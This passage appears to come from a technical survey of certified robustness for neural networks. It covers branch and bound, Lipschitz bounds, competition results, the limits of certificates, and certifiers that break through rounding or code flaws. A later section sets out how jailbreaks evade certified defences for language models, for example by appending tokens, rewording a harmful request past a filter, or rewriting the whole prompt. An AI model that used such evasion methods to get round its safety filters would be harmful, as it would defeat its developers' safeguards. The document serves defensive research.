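
### Branch and bound

Ambiguous units are the only source of error in these linear bounds for a ReLU network. Branch and bound removes them one at a time, by considering separately the inputs that make a unit's sum positive and those that make it negative. Within each case, that ReLU is linear. The certifier then computes a new lower bound for each case. If the bound is positive, it closes the case. Otherwise it splits the case again on another ambiguous unit. Once it has split every ambiguous unit, nothing remains to approximate, so the method is complete.

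At ε = 0.6, splitting on both hidden units of the example gives four cases. If both sums are positive, the margin is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 if both are negative, because the units then output zero. The two mixed cases contain no inputs, because both units receive the same sum, but the certifier still has to prove this. When the first sum is negative and the second positive, the margin is 0 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 0.1. If the certifier bounds this over the whole perturbation set, ignoring the conditions that define the case, it gets a lower bound of −2.1 and cannot certify the case.

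Older tools handled the conditions with a general-purpose solver for linear constraints, which was slow. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) included them in the fast backward calculation. Since the first sum must be negative in this case, adding a positive multiple β of that sum can only lower the expression, so any lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the expression becomes −(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 0.1, which is 0.1, so the margin is positive. The same method works for the other mixed case, and the prediction is certified. The program searches for values of β that give tight bounds, but any positive value gives a valid bound. Wang and colleagues reported speeds up to a thousand times those of the older approach.

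Branch and bound can also show that a prediction is unstable, by finding an input in the perturbation set that changes it. Attacks sometimes miss such inputs. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after a 200-step attack with ten restarts. An exhaustive search found an altered version within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

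### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Each ambiguous unit can double the number of cases, so *n* units can produce 2ⁿ cases, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out. For 300 units, that is about 10⁹⁰ cases. Good bounds can resolve many of them early.

The problem is in the class NP because a counterexample can be checked easily by running the model on it. It is NP-complete because networks can encode logic puzzles that are NP-complete. Such a puzzle asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the unit ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)) outputs 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it doesn't. A few more units can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Some input satisfies all these conditions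 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A certifier that was exact and fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does.

This statement is about the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools, includes 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools solved all 100 networks.

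Results on one standard test also show how much the methods have improved. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver for networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks in the test within the limit of 116 seconds per task, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them.

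### When time runs out

Even a complete certifier may return "unknown" instead of a proof or a counterexample if it has a deadline. Stopping early does not make it unsound, because the bounds it has computed remain valid. But a timeout doesn't show whether the prediction is stable, so a system that requires proof has to abstain. A counterexample, by contrast, shows that the prediction is unstable and that abstaining was warranted.

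Timeouts are fairly common even with limits far too long for real-time uses such as driving. Ladner and colleagues report a test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 10,000 images per model, the verifier left between 1.3% and 14.3% of images undecided for each model, and 5% overall.

Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification is unsuitable for real-time use on networks of any interesting size, and that the approximate verifiers now in use are still too slow. The first point is hard to dispute for a system that must answer at once. A system with minutes or hours to spare, such as an app store screening submissions, could still use branch and bound. The second point is too strong if it includes plain intervals, which take only two model runs to compute.

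### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. Many properties concerned robustness to small changes, while others concerned aircraft, power grids or computer systems. The smallest network had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. Time limits averaged 141 seconds and ranged from 20 seconds for a set of sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

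α,β-CROWN, which builds on the methods of Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, won the 2026 competition. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In 2026 it solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. It solved 92% of the tasks and gave no wrong answers. The next two tools solved 79% and 78%.

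SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It solved 46% of the tasks but produced only 544 proofs. On one set of malware classifiers it solved 149 of 150 tasks, almost as many as the winner, so splitting into cases is sometimes unnecessary.

The winner's results varied widely between sets of tasks.

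| Task | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counter-example | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

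Size alone does not determine difficulty, since the small vision transformers were harder for the tools than the network with 138 million parameters. However, some of the large network's tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, which is discouraging for the self-driving car in the earlier example. The traffic-sign networks were unusual in that most of their weights were restricted to +1 or −1, and the winning tool found counterexamples for most of the tasks.

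The undecided shares are not abstention rates, because the people who proposed the tasks often chose hard ones. In the tasks with 100-class photographs and with vision transformers, they removed images that simple linear bounds could already certify, though everyday inputs would include such images.

Wrong answers are worse than unsolved tasks for a system that abstains, because a false proof would let it release an unstable prediction. The organisers counted at least one wrong answer from eight of the 13 tools. The totals were 955 for a new tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, two for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These totals include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, and Agate's developer attributes many of its errors to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

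The competition can also miss false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept "the property holds" unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. This rule helps SobolBox, which sometimes reports that a property holds after only sampling inputs. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, yet the tool solved every task in two of the sets. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, whereas α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT's method may be better, but nobody can tell from the score. The set's designers had removed most tasks with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose unsound tools. Two other sets provide a better check. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, and the other, where the winner made its only error, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

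### The Lipschitz certificate

A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never moves more than *L* times as far as its input. If a network's list of class scores has a known constant *L* under the l2 distance, the prediction is stable within a radius of

*R* = margin / (√2 × *L*),

where the margin is the lead over the highest-scoring rival. If the leading scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and *L* is 1, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. If *L* is 10, it is only 0.099.

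The √2 comes from the shortest way to close the margin, which is to lower the winning score and raise the rival's by the same amount. If each moves by *t*, the list of scores moves a distance of √2 × *t* and the margin shrinks by 2*t*, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 per unit of distance. An input change of length *d* moves the scores by at most *Ld*, and therefore reduces the margin by at most √2 × *Ld*. For l-infinity perturbations, the same argument gives a certified radius of margin / (2*L*), with *L* measured in that distance.

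The system computes *L* once, before deployment. Each certificate then takes a single run of the model, because the margin is already part of the output. The certifiers of Leino and colleagues and of Tobler and colleagues, from the first section, both work this way.

A small enough *L* is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid value, but usually one that is far too large. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius would be four times smaller than necessary, and each further pair of layers can multiply the error again.

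Brau and colleagues describe networks that avoid this problem. Every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Many of these designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing their length. A penalty during training can bring the weights close to meeting the limit of 1, but does not guarantee that they meet it. To guarantee it, developers can compute the weights with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix, or use a training procedure that never leaves the set of allowed matrices. They must also train for large margins, because a network with *L* = 1 and tiny margins has valid but useless certificates. These restrictions reduce accuracy somewhat.

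The method also excludes standard attention layers, which transformers use to relate the parts of an input to one another. These layers have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply together values computed from the same input. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

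Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a needlessly small radius. In the two-unit example, let the two class scores be *h*₁ + 0.1 and *h*₂. Their exact constant is 2, because moving both inputs equally raises both scores and moves the vector of scores twice as far as the input. The certified radius is 0.1/(2√2), or about 0.035, although no change of any size can alter the label. The constant limits how fast the scores move but does not reflect that they move together.

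### Comparing the certifiers

Randomized smoothing would not abstain needlessly on the two-unit network, because every noisy copy would get the same label, but it does abstain needlessly for other reasons, such as too few copies. Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds return a radius for each input. Intervals and branch and bound only check whether a radius chosen in advance can be certified, so finding the largest certifiable radius with them takes several attempts.

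| | Randomized smoothing | Interval bounds | Branch and bound | Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of guarantee | High-probability, for the majority vote | Deterministic, incomplete | Deterministic, complete given enough time | Deterministic, incomplete |
| Usual distance | l2 | l-infinity | l-infinity | l2 |
| Cost per input | About 100,000 model runs | About two model runs | Seconds to hours, hard to predict | One model run |
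| Model restrictions | Any design, but it must classify noisy inputs well | Layers with computable ranges; usually needs special training | Supported layer types; few ambiguous units | Known, small Lipschitz constant; no standard attention |
| Main cause of needless abstention | Sampling error and worst-case assumptions about the model | Lost dependence between units | Timeouts | Scores assumed to change at the maximum rate in the worst direction |

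## What a certificate leaves unproved

### Certificates for wrong labels

All of these certifiers establish that a label is stable, but none has access to the true label. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes, as an extreme example, a model that assigns the same label to every possible input with 75% of the votes. Randomized smoothing would certify all of its predictions, although the model has learned nothing.

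A certified radius bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model labels differently. Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the original input is unaltered and correctly labelled. Researchers know that both conditions hold for a test set, but nobody knows this for an input that arrives in use. If an attacker has already altered a picture and the model has mislabelled it, the nearest differently labelled input may be one the model gets right, and the certificate then applies to the wrong label. That certificate looks the same as one for an unaltered, correctly labelled picture, so the operator cannot use it to detect tampering.

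The larger worry for Cullen and colleagues is that an operator who hears that a model is "certifiably robust" may see no need for other defenses. Certificates can also help an attacker, who learns from each radius where not to search, so they would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They argue that the only reliable information an operator now gets from a certifier is that it failed to certify an input.

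A large certified radius is poor evidence that a label is right, because attackers can obtain one for a wrong label with changes that are hard to see. Vo, Haq and colleagues report doing this with ImageNet photographs in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. One photograph had a certified radius of 0.40 for its correct label. An altered copy, at an l2 distance of 4, received a wrong label with a radius of 1.23. The attack's success rate reached nearly 100% against three smoothed models voting together with σ = 0.25.

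### When the attacker stays within the radius

The guarantee still holds in these results, as Vo and colleagues point out. Every picture within 1.23 of the altered photograph gets the same wrong label. The original lies outside that region because the attack moved the photograph ten times as far as the original's certified radius of 0.40. Two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so the two pictures must be at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart.

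In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) state a theorem that if the attacker can move an input by no more than the certified radius, any label the system releases is the one the model gives the original input. If that label is wrong, the model would have made the same mistake without any attack.

Mangal and colleagues prove that a certified input is not an adversarial example, assuming that the attacker stays within the radius. Cullen and colleagues assume nothing about the attacker and conclude that a certificate provides no information about whether anyone has attacked the input. The two conclusions are compatible because their assumptions differ.

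An operator needs to know whether the required radius exceeds the changes an attacker could make unnoticed. For large photographs, it usually doesn't. An l2 distance of 4, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, changes each value by about 2.6 steps on the 8-bit scale, which few people would notice. Yet with noise of σ = 1.0, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 3.81, and typical radii are much smaller.

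### Changes outside the perturbation set

Attackers can also make changes too large for a small certified radius to cover. Mangal and colleagues list spectacle frames and T-shirts that defeat face recognition, and stickers that make a vehicle misidentify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A black sticker over a white patch of 20 by 20 pixels changes 1,200 colour values by the full range of 1.0, which gives an l2 distance of about 35 and the largest possible l-infinity distance. Rotating or shifting a picture can also change many values at once, although the difference would hardly matter to a person.

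An attacker may use a different distance measure from the certifier's. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion from l2 to l-infinity. In an image with *d* colour values, an l2 certificate of radius *r* guarantees an l-infinity radius of only *r*/√*d*, because changing every value by ε gives an l2 distance of ε√*d*. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √*d* is about 388, so an l2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an l-infinity radius of about 1/388, or 0.66/255, which is less than one step on the 8-bit scale.

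Attacks in the l-infinity literature often use a radius of 8/255. The table shows what an l2 certifier would need to cover such an attack. Its last column uses 3.81σ, the largest radius that a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can certify.

| Image | Colour values | l-infinity radius from an l2 radius of 1.0 | l2 radius needed for 8/255 | Smallest σ that could certify it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
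| Grey digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 9.1/255 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Small colour photograph, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

Noise with σ = 0.46 is usable on small photographs, but σ = 3.2 is more than three times the range from black to white and would leave hardly anything of the picture.

Converting from l-infinity to l2 is no better. An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031, because a slightly larger l2 perturbation applied to a single input value would fall outside the certified set. In either direction, the conversion shows only where the guarantee ends, and an adversarial example may or may not exist beyond that point.

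### Why other noise does not help

The factor of √*d* seems largely unavoidable for the l-infinity distance, even with noise other than Gaussian. Gaussian noise is spherically symmetric and therefore suits the l2 distance. Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that other noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other distances, but three papers from 2020 largely ruled this out for l-infinity.

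Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each colour value from the same symmetric distribution. The certificate must hold for every base model that fits the observed votes, so a single such model that is easy to attack limits what can be certified.

1. Take a model that adds up all the colour values and compares the total with a threshold.
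2. Noise with standard deviation σ in each value gives the total a standard deviation of only σ√*d*, because the ups and downs tend to cancel.
3. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by ε*d*, with no cancellation.
4. A change of ε = σ/√*d* therefore moves the total by one whole standard deviation, and a few such steps overturn the vote.

This is the arithmetic by which Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in the first place. It gives the upper limit

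largest certifiable l-infinity radius ≤ σ/(2√2 × √*d*) × (1/√(1 − *pA*) + 1/√*pB*).

For a 224 by 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, no noise of this kind can certify more than about 2.3/255. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, so the best possible noise could certify at most about three times as much. Uniform noise over a fixed range, a natural choice for l-infinity, is far worse because its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*d* rather than 1/√*d*. With the same σ, it cannot certify even 0.01/255 on this image, however one-sided the vote.

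In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption that the noise is independent. To protect every base model, the distribution of noisy copies must still overlap heavily with the original distribution after any shift the attacker can make. An l-infinity attacker can make shifts of l2 length ε√*d* in many perpendicular directions, so the distribution must be wide in nearly all of them. For a fixed radius, the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the colour values must grow in proportion to *d*. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies *d* by 49, so the theorem's minimum standard deviation rises sevenfold. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an l2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √*d* is close to the best smoothing can do.

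*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that no scheme that relies only on how often the base model returns each label can achieve more than trivial certified accuracy at l-infinity radii much above the order of 1/√*d*. This holds even if the noise changes from one input to the next. The theorem limits accuracy directly, whereas a requirement for large noise, as the paper observes, does not by itself prove that the smoothed classifier is useless. The theorem does not apply to certifiers that use more information about the model, such as interval bounds and branch and bound, which work from the network's weights.

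The choice of noise does matter for some other distances. Yang and colleagues certified ImageNet predictions under the l1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. At an l1 radius of 2.0, uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 42%, and an earlier method with a different noise distribution gave 26%.

Whether l2 certificates also suffer in high dimension depends on which measure of the noise stays fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a limit on the l2 radius that contains the factor 5/√*d* and describes the radius as shrinking as the dimension *d* grows, whereas Kumar and colleagues say that l2 has no such dependence. The 5/√*d* multiplies the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise is about σ√*d*, so the product is about 5σ for an image of any size. The l2 radius therefore need not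 shrink if the noise on each colour value stays the same. It shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays the same, so that each value receives less.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about certifiers use exact real numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited precision. If a program rounds a certified radius up, an adversarial example may lie between the true radius and the computed one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found many such cases in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*.

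Jin and colleagues began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. For one handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925. An altered copy at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924, just inside that radius, got a different label. On randomly generated linear classifiers, the search found such attacks in about half of all cases, as expected if rounding goes up as often as down. Some of these attacks counted only because of rounding in their measured length. When the researchers counted only attacks whose true length was provably within the computed radius, the rate fell to about 5%.

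Each neural-network test found an altered input that changed the label, measured its distance from the original and used a verifier to check whether that distance was safe. Beta-CROWN, the fast branch-and-bound method, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such cases on a very small network. A general-purpose solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on an ordinary network. These tests used the looser way of measuring the attack.

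The results for randomized smoothing are harder to interpret. The attack's highest success rate was 21%, although the certifier's permitted failure rate was 0.1%. Each vote behind that figure used only 100 noisy copies, and the attack succeeded if the certified class lost the vote at any of 1,000 nearby inputs, so chance alone could change the winner of a close vote. The rate fell to 4.8% with 10,000 copies, which also suggests that sampling, not rounding, caused much of the 21%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two effects.

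In most of these cases the practical harm is slight, because an attacker who gains a change in the thirteenth decimal place has almost no advantage over one who steps just outside the true radius. But the error has no fixed limit, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a sound remedy in general. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large inputs whose radius was wrong by about 1,000.

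Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and carries both through the whole calculation. It reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. This applies the idea behind interval bound propagation to the computer's rounding errors. On the random linear classifiers, it reduced the attack's success rate to zero. They did not test it on neural-network verifiers.

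### Flaws in certifier code

Rounding is only one way a program can depart from its proof. Tobler and colleagues, whose rescaled digit network appeared in the first section, found three flaws in the same certifier software. Two of the flaws made the estimate of the Lipschitz constant *L* too small, and therefore the certified radius too large.

- The rescaling attack exploited a safeguard against division by zero. At each step the program divided a list of numbers by its length plus 10⁻⁹. For layers with very small weights, the length was smaller than the added amount, and repeated division shrank the estimate of *L*.
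- The comparison of class scores failed in the case of a tie. If every class had the same score, the program certified the prediction at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs of this kind.
- With weights near the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic handles at full precision, the program rounded *L* to zero. It then certified every prediction at every radius.

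The design also had a weakness. To estimate how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, the program used a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small, even if the code has no bugs.

The certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote to replace it approaches the value from above, so stopping early only makes the radius smaller. It also calculates with exact fractions. Its main drawback is the time needed before deployment. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for a digit-recognition network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying a prediction took about 8 milliseconds. The new certifier certified 95.74% of digit predictions at an l2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old one.

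It handles only a simple kind of network, without biases (the constants that layers normally add to their sums). The program verifier also checked the code against a specification that describes a network computing with exact numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. Closing this gap would require bounds on the network's own rounding error.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification research needs a shared library with reviewed code and proofs, in place of separate research programs that few people have audited. They point to OpenDP, a library for protecting personal data in statistics, whose developers review both before accepting a contribution.

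### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal and colleagues accept several of these points, including that few practitioners use certified defenses and that limiting attacks to small distances is a poor model of real attackers. They still think certification is worthwhile, mainly because it ends the cycle in which somebody publishes a defense and somebody else breaks it. Certified accuracy holds for every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

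If a model's certified accuracy is 60% at radius *r*, no attacker who stays within *r* can push its accuracy below 60%, because its predictions on the inputs counted in that 60% stay correct under any such attack. The theorem behind this guarantee assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2*r* apart and that changes within *r* don't alter the true label. It is about accuracy over the population the inputs come from, so an estimate from a finite test set has some sampling error.

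One defense of certifying small distances is that nothing better is available. People want stability under every change that preserves a picture's meaning, but nobody can define that set of changes formally. A second model could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker could then fool both models at once, and the proof would be worthless. Small distances can also help certify other kinds of change. For example, the rotations of a picture by up to five degrees do not form a ball around it, but the angle lies in a small interval, which a certifier can work with.

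They also regard stability under tiny changes as a minimum requirement. A model that changes its answer because of invisible noise is relying on something unrelated to the object in the picture, so there is little reason to trust it with larger changes. This is a persuasive reason to want stability, but it doesn't show that a stable model is secure. Cullen and colleagues object mainly to presenting it as if it did. They accept that certificates may improve security somewhat, but expect the word "guarantee" to make operators complacent.

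The argument for runtime certification is even narrower, because it depends on a plausible limit on what the attacker can do. Some settings have such a limit, such as those where an attacker can only add faint noise to a signal. Where an attacker can submit any file, the limit is a guess. Mangal and colleagues also note that a failed check carries no guarantee and that attackers can exploit failed checks to force a system to abstain.

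### What a perturbation set means for language models

Language models receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token cannot change by 1/255, as a pixel can, so researchers count edits, such as the tokens an attacker replaces or adds. Edit counts reflect changes in meaning even less well than distances between images do. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction with one edit, and a paraphrase may replace nearly every token without changing the meaning.

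The output is also text, not a label. Two answers can be worded differently and be equally acceptable, so a certificate has to concern some property of the answer, usually whether the model refuses a harmful request. Most of this work is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse.

A procedure called erase-and-check gives one of the simplest guarantees, which covers attacks that append at most *d* tokens to a harmful prompt. A filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, checks the whole prompt and then every version with the last 1, 2, … up to *d* tokens removed. The system rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these harmful. One of them is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter labels that prompt correctly, the system is certain to reject every extended copy, whatever the added tokens are.

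The guarantee is as good as the filter is on unaltered harmful prompts, and it does not depend on how the attack works. Covering 20 added tokens takes 21 runs of the filter, but if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the system must try every combination of removals. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to five insertions, that means checking about 79 million versions. Each extra check also increases the chance of rejecting a harmless prompt. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts would reject 19% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks, though the true figure would be lower because real versions resemble one another. A harmful request reworded so that the filter does not recognise it still gets through, because the guarantee covers only added tokens.

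### Smoothing a prompt

Other methods adapt randomized smoothing. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) credits it with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, but criticises the certificate's assumption that an attack always fails once *k* or more of its characters change. In tests, the success rates of two well-known types of attack declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after *k* changes, and derives the defense's success probability from that.

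The outcome depends heavily on the measured value of ε. If each of ten copies independently resists the attack with probability 0.9, the probability that at least six resist is 99.8%. If each resists with probability 0.6, it falls to 63%. The weaker assumption is more plausible, but it is still an assumption about the attack. Researchers estimate ε from existing attacks, and a new attack may be less sensitive to changes. A certificate for an image classifier covers every member of the perturbation set, but neither version of this certificate does.

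Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a guarantee over every possible edit to a limited number of tokens. Their method makes copies of a prompt, keeping its fixed structure and randomly removing parts of the rest from each copy. Suppose the changeable part has 100 tokens, the attacker has replaced five, and each copy keeps ten tokens at random. A copy then has a 58% chance of missing all five replacements, in which case the attack cannot affect it. The attack can affect at most 42% of the copies, so an outcome with more than 92% of the copies' votes would also have won without the attack.

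The guarantee covers only a few replaced tokens. If an attacker replaces seven, more than half of the copies contain at least one replaced token, and even a unanimous vote no longer guarantees the result. Keeping fewer tokens in each copy helps, but covering 20 replacements out of 100 tokens would mean keeping only three per copy, and few models can judge a request from three tokens.

Cheng and colleagues address this by training the model to work with incomplete text. With Llama 3, an open-weight language model, their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It preserved 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not a certified rate. Although they call the certificate deterministic, in a real system it would hold only with high probability.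 The counting argument is exact, but the system would have to estimate the share of the vote from a sample, because in the example there are about 17 trillion ways to keep ten tokens out of 100.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) addresses the same loss of quality by disrupting each copy of the prompt and then restoring it to ordinary language before the model answers. The paper derives a bound on the probability that the defense succeeds and the amount of disruption this requires. It reports better safety and usefulness than earlier defenses, including against attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. A guarantee limited to a small number of edits does not cover a complete rewrite, so a guarantee against such attacks has to depend on how the attack responds to disruption, as SmoothLLM's does.

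### Certifying the output instead

Domain certification, a method from 2025, avoids having to define what counts as a small change to a prompt. Its guarantee covers every prompt and limits what the system can output. For example, a company might want a tax assistant that almost never produces text about anything else. The company would train a second, usually smaller model, called the guide, only on text about tax. The guide assigns each possible answer *y* a probability *G(y)* without seeing the user's prompt.

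1. The main model draws an answer *y* to the prompt *x*, which it does with probability *L(y|x)*.
2. The system releases the answer only if *L(y|x)* is at most *c* × *G(y)*, where *c* is a limit that the developer chooses and that may depend on the answer's length.
3. Otherwise it draws again, up to *T* times in all, and then abstains.

For any prompt *x*, the system releases a particular answer *y* with probability at most *T* × *c* × *G(y)*. If *L(y|x)* is above *c* × *G(y)*, the system never releases *y*. Otherwise, each of at most *T* draws produces *y* with probability at most *c* × *G(y)*. A jailbreak can change *L(y|x)* by any amount, but *G(y)* stays the same because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input.

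If the guide gives an off-topic answer a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, with *c* = 10²⁰ and *T* = 5, the system releases that answer with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰. This limit covers only one exact sequence of words, and there are vastly many off-topic answers. Limiting the chance of releasing any of them requires adding up their probabilities under the guide. If the total is 10⁻¹⁵, the same formula gives a limit of 500,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never more than 1.

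A smaller *c* tightens the guarantee but makes the system abstain more often. The guide isn't given the user's question, so it assigns a low probability to any specific answer, including a good one that repeats the user's own figures. The developer has to set *c* high enough to let such answers through. The method also requires an extra model run for each sampled answer, and it restricts only the subject of the answer, so wrong advice about tax can pass as easily as right advice.

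## How much accuracy certification costs

Deterministic certifiers rarely produce useful certificates for ordinary networks, so developers train networks specifically to be certifiable. These networks make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network of moderate size labels about 95% of unaltered test images correctly. The best networks trained with interval bounds label about 80% correctly when trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, and between 50% and 60% when trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

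### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin of the right class over the wrong one. Certified training adds a worst-case loss, which puts into the same formula the lowest margin that the bounds allow anywhere in the perturbation set. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

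total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss.

Lowering κ from 1 towards 0 shifts the emphasis of training from clean accuracy to certified robustness. The radius starts at zero and grows during training, which keeps the early stages stable.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four methods.

- IBP uses the formula above with interval bounds.
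- CROWN-IBP uses the same formula, but its worst-case loss is β × (loss from mixed bounds) + (1 − β) × (loss from interval bounds). The mixed bounds use intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores. A larger β means tighter bounds but more computation.
- SABR runs an attack on the image and computes interval bounds only for a small box around the altered copy, with τ times the full radius. A small τ preserves clean accuracy, and a large τ makes the network easier to certify.
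- MTL-IBP uses α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss on the altered copy that an attack finds). A larger α makes the network easier to certify and lowers clean accuracy.

Suppose the margin on an image is 3, the lowest margin an attack finds is 1, and the interval bound is −2. The corresponding losses are 0.05, 0.31 and 2.13. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 2.13, because the attack may have missed the worst input and the bound may be too pessimistic. With α = 0.5, the MTL-IBP loss is 1.22 and comes mostly from the interval bound. With α = 0.002, it is 0.32, almost the same as the loss under attack.

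SABR and MTL-IBP can underestimate the worst case during training. The certificates are still sound, because a separate certifier checks the finished network.

Training with tighter linear bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training with intervals, the loosest bounds available. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that explains why: tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

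### The trade-off curves in 2026

Changing the weights moves a method along a curve from high clean accuracy to high certified accuracy. Most earlier papers reported one point per method, and different papers chose their points by different criteria. Kaulen and colleagues tried to find the whole curve for each method.

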